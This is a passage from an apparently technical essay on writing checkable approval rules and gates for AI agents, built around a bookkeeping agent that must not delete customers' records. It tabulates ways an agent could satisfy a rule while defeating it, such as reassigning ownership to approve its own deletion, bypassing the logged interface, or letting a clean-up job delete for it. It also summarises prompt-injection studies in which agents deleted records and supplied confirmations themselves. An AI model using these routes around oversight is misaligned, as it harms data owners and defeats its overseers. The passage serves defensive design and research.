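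Dalrymple has moved some way towards this position. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he argues that recent models have learned what it means to be good, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found a general concept of goodness, and that models give contradictory answers depending on how someone asks. Dalrymple concedes that models still often try to deceive their users. Even if he is right about what models understand, that doesn't establish how they will behave.

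Because the document is written in ordinary language, it can rely on far more background than its writers could spell out. That background is spread through the model's parameters, so it can't be inspected as a list of premises, and a retrained model may interpret the same sentence differently. The document also doesn't define an exact set of permitted behaviours, so a prover can't show that the model always complies, and a tool like DafnyCert can't show that the text is too weak. Dalrymple and colleagues put natural-language specifications interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7.

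Developers can still test compliance, with people or other models as judges, but this only gives a success rate on the cases they tried. They can prove compliance with some individual rules. For example, a machine can check that an agent never deletes a file outside a given folder, provided that every deletion goes through a checked interface. There is no comparable way to prove that the agent never misleads its user.

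## A worked example: one checkable requirement for an AI agent

Few people would dispute the requirement "The agent does not delete a customer's records without the owner's approval", and it is narrow enough for a program to check. Suppose a bookkeeping service runs an AI agent that corrects and tidies its customers' records. Each record has an owner, the person at the customer's firm who decides what happens to it. The service logs the agent's actions, and a program called a gate can block an action before it runs.

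### The sentence as a rule over the log

Written over this log, the sentence becomes

∀r □( delete(r) → ◆ approve(owner(r), r) ).

- r stands for a record, and ∀r means "for every record r".
- □ means "always", that is, at every step of the log.
- delete(r) is true at a step where the agent deletes r.
- → means "if … then".
- ◆ means "at some earlier step".
- owner(r) is the owner of r, and approve(p, r) is true at a step where the person p approves the deletion of r.

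Suppose Ana owns records 17 and 18, and the log contains approve(Ana, 17), delete(17) and delete(18), in that order. Deleting record 17 satisfies the rule, but deleting record 18 violates it because no earlier step contains approve(Ana, 18).

The rule refers only to the past, so the gate can decide as soon as the agent proposes a deletion. Rules about the future are harder to enforce. If every deletion must eventually lead to a notice to the owner, an unfinished log can't prove a violation, since the notice may still come. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) leaves such a duty open and counts it as a failure only if it is still unmet when the session ends. Small differences in a formula can also change which sessions pass. One of the paper's example policies forbids refunds before an approval but also requires that an approval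 occur, so a session in which nobody wanted a refund would fail.

In Jackson's terms, the formula is a specification S, because it refers only to logged events. The sentence is the requirement R, because it concerns customers' records and their owners' decisions. Deriving R from S requires environment assumptions about what "delete", "approve" and "owner" refer to.

### Seven behaviours that satisfy the rule

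The earlier cases suggest questions to ask about the rule. Each one leads to a behaviour that satisfies the formula and defeats its purpose.

| Question | Earlier case | Behaviour that satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does overwriting count as deletion? | Euclid's readers supplied what the text left out | The agent blanks every field of record 17, and the log contains update(17) |
| Did the owner see what she approved? | Bybit's signers saw a false display | The screen reads "Tidy old entries", and Ana clicks "Yes" |
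| Can the agent reuse an old approval? | A thief could replay a key fob's code | Ana approves a deletion in March and later restores the record, and the agent deletes it again in June |
| Can small permitted edits add up to a deletion? | Balancer's rounding errors accumulated | The agent blanks one field a day until none is left |
| Can another program act for the agent? | In Lowe's attack, the intruder got A to decrypt a message | The agent shortens the storage period, and a nightly clean-up program deletes the record |
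| Does the log contain every action? | Verified systems failed in unverified interface code | The agent removes the database file from the command line, which the service doesn't log |
| Does pressure to finish reward an unlisted route? | Optimizers exploited whatever the score left out | Told to free up storage by evening, the agent makes itself the owner of record 17, approves the deletion and carries it out |

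The last behaviour works because the formula refers to whoever owns the record at the time of deletion and does not prevent the agent from changing the owner.

Models do supply approvals themselves when the software lets them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way to give language models access to outside software. Some run only if the call includes the setting confirm=true, which the model can add. In one test, the user asked an agent to delete an old draft, and a list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records too. Four of five low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of their 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the tool required the setting but the planted text didn't mention it, models tried to delete the records 169 times and succeeded 127 times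 by adding the setting themselves. A log that recorded that setting as the owner's approval would satisfy the rule.

### Stating the rule over the records' condition

In the original formula, "delete" refers to a kind of tool call, but a tool's name and description don't reliably show what it does. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for destructive tools by their names, descriptions and safety labels. In the 40 software projects they examined in full, it flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools found in the code. A tool can also call other tools, so one labelled "read" may contain a dangerous operation. *DADL* (2026), which proposes a language for describing company tools, therefore checks each basic operation separately.

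The repair is to refer to the records' condition. Let lose(r) be true of an action if the owner could retrieve some value in r before the action and can't retrieve it afterwards. The rule becomes

∀r □( lose(r) → ◆ approve(owner(r), r) ).

This covers blanking the fields, removing Ana's access, and encrypting the record and then throwing away the key. It also removes a needless restriction, because the agent may now delete one of two identical copies without asking.

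However, the gate now has to know an action's effects in advance. People can write down the effects of each tool, as Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did for 199 tools in *LEANGUARD*. Nobody can list the effects of a general command line, so their gate refuses such tools. Calls to these tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped in simulated attacks. The written effects may also be wrong, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes checks that compare a tool's observed behaviour with its declared behaviour.

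Another method is to run the action provisionally and examine what changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a language model receives a report of a command's effects and decides whether to keep the result. A report made right after the command runs can miss later effects, such as the nightly clean-up, so the model is instructed to look for anything the command sets up to run at a later installation or startup.

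### Binding the approval to an object and a time

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports two mistakes made while building an approval system. An early version checked only a description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval for one action and run another. A later version let agents reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8% of what it should have. The rate rose to 100% when each approval worked only once. Commercial products have similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 published security advisories. In 12, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a script, setting or policy had changed.

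For the bookkeeping service, each approval could therefore contain the person's name, the record, the exact change, an expiry time, a serial number and a fingerprint of the record. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the record's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the code. Let valid(a, r) mean that an earlier approval meets all these conditions for action a on record r:

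- The person is the owner according to a register that the agent can't change.
- The action makes exactly the approved change.
- The fingerprint matches the record's present contents.
- The approval hasn't expired.
- No earlier action has used its serial number.

The rule is now

∀r □( action a causes lose(r) → valid(a, r) ).

Suppose that at 10:00 Ana approves the deletion of record 17. The approval has serial number 902 and expires at 11:00. If a colleague adds an invoice at 10:05, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate refuses the deletion. If nobody changes the record, the agent can delete it at 10:10, which uses up number 902. If Ana restores the record at 10:30, the agent needs a new approval to delete it again.

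The gate has to mark number 902 as used before the deletion starts. Otherwise, if the connection fails partway, the agent may repeat an action that has already succeeded. Sankar and colleagues' system reserves a single-use operation before the tool runs and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown.

These conditions don't establish that Ana understood the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both allowed.

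Half the requests in the study violated the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55.0% of these violations when they saw a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the instructions and a full log in time order. They approved 24.2% with a third display, which used the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference could range from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more.

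### Limiting cumulative change

The rule about lost values is too strict for everyday work. Correcting a phone number destroys the old number, so the agent would have to ask Ana about every correction. But if the service lets the agent change two of a record's 20 fields at a time without asking, ten such edits can replace the whole record.

To prevent this, the gate can compare each record with the last version its owner approved. Let d(r) be the number of fields in that version whose values the owner can no longer retrieve, and let D be the total of d(r) over all records. The rule becomes

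∀r □( action a raises d(r) → (d(r) ≤ 2 ∧ D ≤ 100) ∨ valid(a, r) ),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and d(r) and D after the arrow are the counts that would result from the action. After one edit that changes two fields, d(r) is 2. Changing two other fields would raise it to 4, so the agent has to ask Ana. If she approves, the new version becomes the basis for comparison and d(r) returns to 0.

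The limit on D protects the customers as a group. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an alleged case where Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that speed, an agent would reach a limit of 100 in about a fifth of a second, so the gate has to enforce the limit automatically. *AGATE* (2026) puts similar limits on approvals given in advance, including caps on the cumulative amount and the number of uses.

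The revised rule no longer guarantees what the original sentence requires, because the service lets the agent destroy up to 100 values without approval so that it can do ordinary work. Even if the agent destroys only two fields, they may be the two that matter most, such as a bank account and a tax number, so the service could set the limit for those fields to zero.

### What has to remain an environment assumption

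The gate uses only its own records, so the rule can't establish that those records match the world. The service needs an explicit set of environment assumptions under which they do match. Each assumption needs someone responsible for it, a check while the agent is running, and a safe response if the check fails.

| Assumption | Responsible | Run-time check | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change passes through the gate, which identifies its effects correctly | Database team | Compare the gate's log with the database's own journal every minute | Suspend the agent's access and restore the records |
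| The screen displays the real change, and only the owner can approve it | Security team | Send the owner a separate message describing each approved change | Cancel all open approvals |
| The owner understands the request | Design team | Include occasional test requests that the owner should refuse | Have a member of staff phone the owner before any deletion |
| The register names the right owner | Accounts team | Flag records whose owner changed in the past week | Treat the owner as unknown and refuse |
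| Staff can restore old versions | Backup team | Restore a random record every night and compare it | Count every overwritten value as lost |
| No other person or program deletes records for the agent | Operations manager | Flag deletions that follow the agent's messages or changes to settings | Hold these deletions for a day |

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows why the first row matters. Its main theorem, like the one in *Containment Verification*, holds whatever the language model proposes, but only if actions pass through the monitor and the monitor identifies them correctly. In practice, incomplete records can also weaken detection. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the event record, their monitor's detection rate for violations that depend on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%.

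A check every minute would also be too slow to prevent much of the damage. At 466 deletions a second, an agent that got around the gate could delete about 28,000 files before the next comparison. Giving the agent a password that works only through the gate is safer, with the comparison used to detect mistakes in that arrangement. Backups matter too, because damage can happen before a check detects it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

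The last row includes people because an agent that can't delete a record can still ask an employee to do it. A gate on tool calls doesn't check what the agent writes. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the agent's text succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the gate and 41.0% without it.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens when an assumption is false, so the safe responses have to be written separately. Xiao and colleagues' monitor therefore reports a broken assumption separately from a violation by the agent, and it can block an action in either case. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which have to detect when visibility or their sensors no longer match the conditions under which engineers validated them, and work out what that means for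 safe operation.

### What the stricter rule costs

Under the final rule, a customer's move to a new office can change four fields, so the agent has to wait for Ana, even if she is on holiday. If the agent is correcting one outdated value in 3,000 records, it has to stop after 100. If an owner has died, nobody can give the required approval, although the law may require the service to delete the record. The original sentence has this problem too. The blocked work shows that the requirement should have included an exception, and somebody has to decide who may approve in the owner's place.

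The service can avoid many of these delays by keeping old versions. An edit then loses nothing, so d(r) stays at 0, and only the permanent removal of old versions needs approval. Krentsel and colleagues likewise recommend that an agent take only reversible actions when nobody is available to answer a question, and that irreversible actions require explicit approval.

Sankar and colleagues measured how the gate affects task completion when the agent can get approval and when it can't. In one set of tests, five small Qwen models could read records but had no way to get approval for changes. Direct attack success fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tests, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In another benchmark, where simulated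 customers could approve changes, task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with it when the agent received an explanation of each refusal. That difference was not statistically significant.

Asking more often also leads to more needless prompts. Yao and colleagues estimated what would happen if every application asked about each tool not labelled as safe. Among combinations of an application and a destructive tool, the share that run without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. For tools that their program had flagged but that turned out to be harmless, though, the share of combinations that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see many needless prompts tend to click through them, which weakens the assumption that an approval reflects a decision.

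A stricter rule can also block work by mistake. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, reports nine conditions that referred to information the tool never receives. Each would have blocked the tool permanently, because nothing could satisfy it. A quick comparison with the tool's list of inputs found all nine.

### Checked policies on tool calls

Several research systems already enforce rules like the one about deletion. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates "before" rules into logical formulas, and an automatic solver checks each proposed call against them. On customer-service tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the policy from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5 improved similarly.

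Xiao and colleagues compared their monitor with less formal methods in seven customer-service settings:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy given | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Xiao and colleagues' monitor | 90% | 98% |

An exact check thus did much less harm to permitted work than asking a language model to be careful. But the settings favour exact checks, because each task came with explicit rules and numerical limits.

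Researchers also use other notations. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language for database queries. *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of calls as patterns, and it lets a language model judge conditions that nobody can state exactly. Sankar and colleagues go further and use Lean to prove that the gate's decisions match a separate definition of what the rules mean. If information is missing, the gate refuses.

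A score of 100% still means only compliance with the written rule. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formal version, which they call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore go through unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card. Sankar and colleagues illustrate an attack that works in almost the same way, in which planted text makes an agent try to use an attacker's gift card. Their rules block it because the card isn't on the customer's account.

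*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' actions, tests its premises more systematically. It models an approval system in Tamarin, the prover used to analyze WPA2, and explicitly states the premises of its 53 lemmas. An attack reappears when any one of these premises is dropped. This is good evidence that every listed premise is needed, but it can't show that the list is complete.

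Deployed software is far behind these systems. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits that run agents, 32 have no approval step by default. The tools and the software that runs agents often rely on each other to ask for confirmation. One mapping tool skips its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Much as with WPA2's handshake and encryption, each part depends on a condition that the other doesn't guarantee.

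### Revising the rule and recording what remains open

Suppose a customer named Ben complains that his invoices have lost their receipts. The agent had emptied a shared folder, and the records contained only links to the files in it. Every field kept its value, so d(r) stayed at 0 and the gate allowed the action. Krentsel and colleagues propose an assurance–revision loop for such cases, which the service could apply as follows:

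1. Preserve the log and the affected records so that staff can reproduce what happened.
2. Determine what was at fault. If the gate had miscounted, the program would need fixing. Here the rule permitted something Ben rejects, so the requirement needs to change.
3. Count linked files as part of a record, and add a test in which the agent tries to empty a shared folder.
4. Run all the checks again.
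5. Release the new version to a few customers first, with a stated condition for stopping and a tested way to go back.

They also recommend recording who is responsible for each such lesson, where it applies and when to review it, because old repairs can become harmful when circumstances change. Reviewers can start the loop before anyone complains. Krentsel and colleagues want them to search for behaviour that satisfies the requirements but defeats their purpose, which the seven questions are also meant to help find.

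Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a document for recording the results before anyone writes the software. Their Verification Contract lists guarantees that a test could refute, the evidence each one needs, and questions that nobody has settled. A person approves it, and the agent that builds the software can't change it afterwards. For the deletion rule, it might contain:

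- **Guarantees:** no action makes more than two of a record's approved values unrecoverable without a valid approval, and no approval works twice.
- **Evidence:** tests with random sequences of edits, restorations and repeated requests, and deliberately broken versions of the gate that the tests must catch.
- **Open questions:** who approves when an owner has died, and what happens when two owners disagree?

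The contract is similar to an assumption list, but it also specifies what would count as adequate evidence. Sion and April haven't tested the contract, but they have tested the related idea that someone other than the builder should check the software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, and the same model wrote tests for them without access to the builder's conversation. These tests detected 95.4% of the planted faults on average, compared with 85.1% for the builder's own tests. A verifier from another company did no better than the builder.

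The independent tests were less reliable as a condition for release. They blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, and in eight after the researchers allowed for a fault in their own test software. Verifiers that read the specification before the code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. But the paper's sample contract, which concerns users' access to documents, includes the question of whether an administrator may read all of them, and no verifier raised it.
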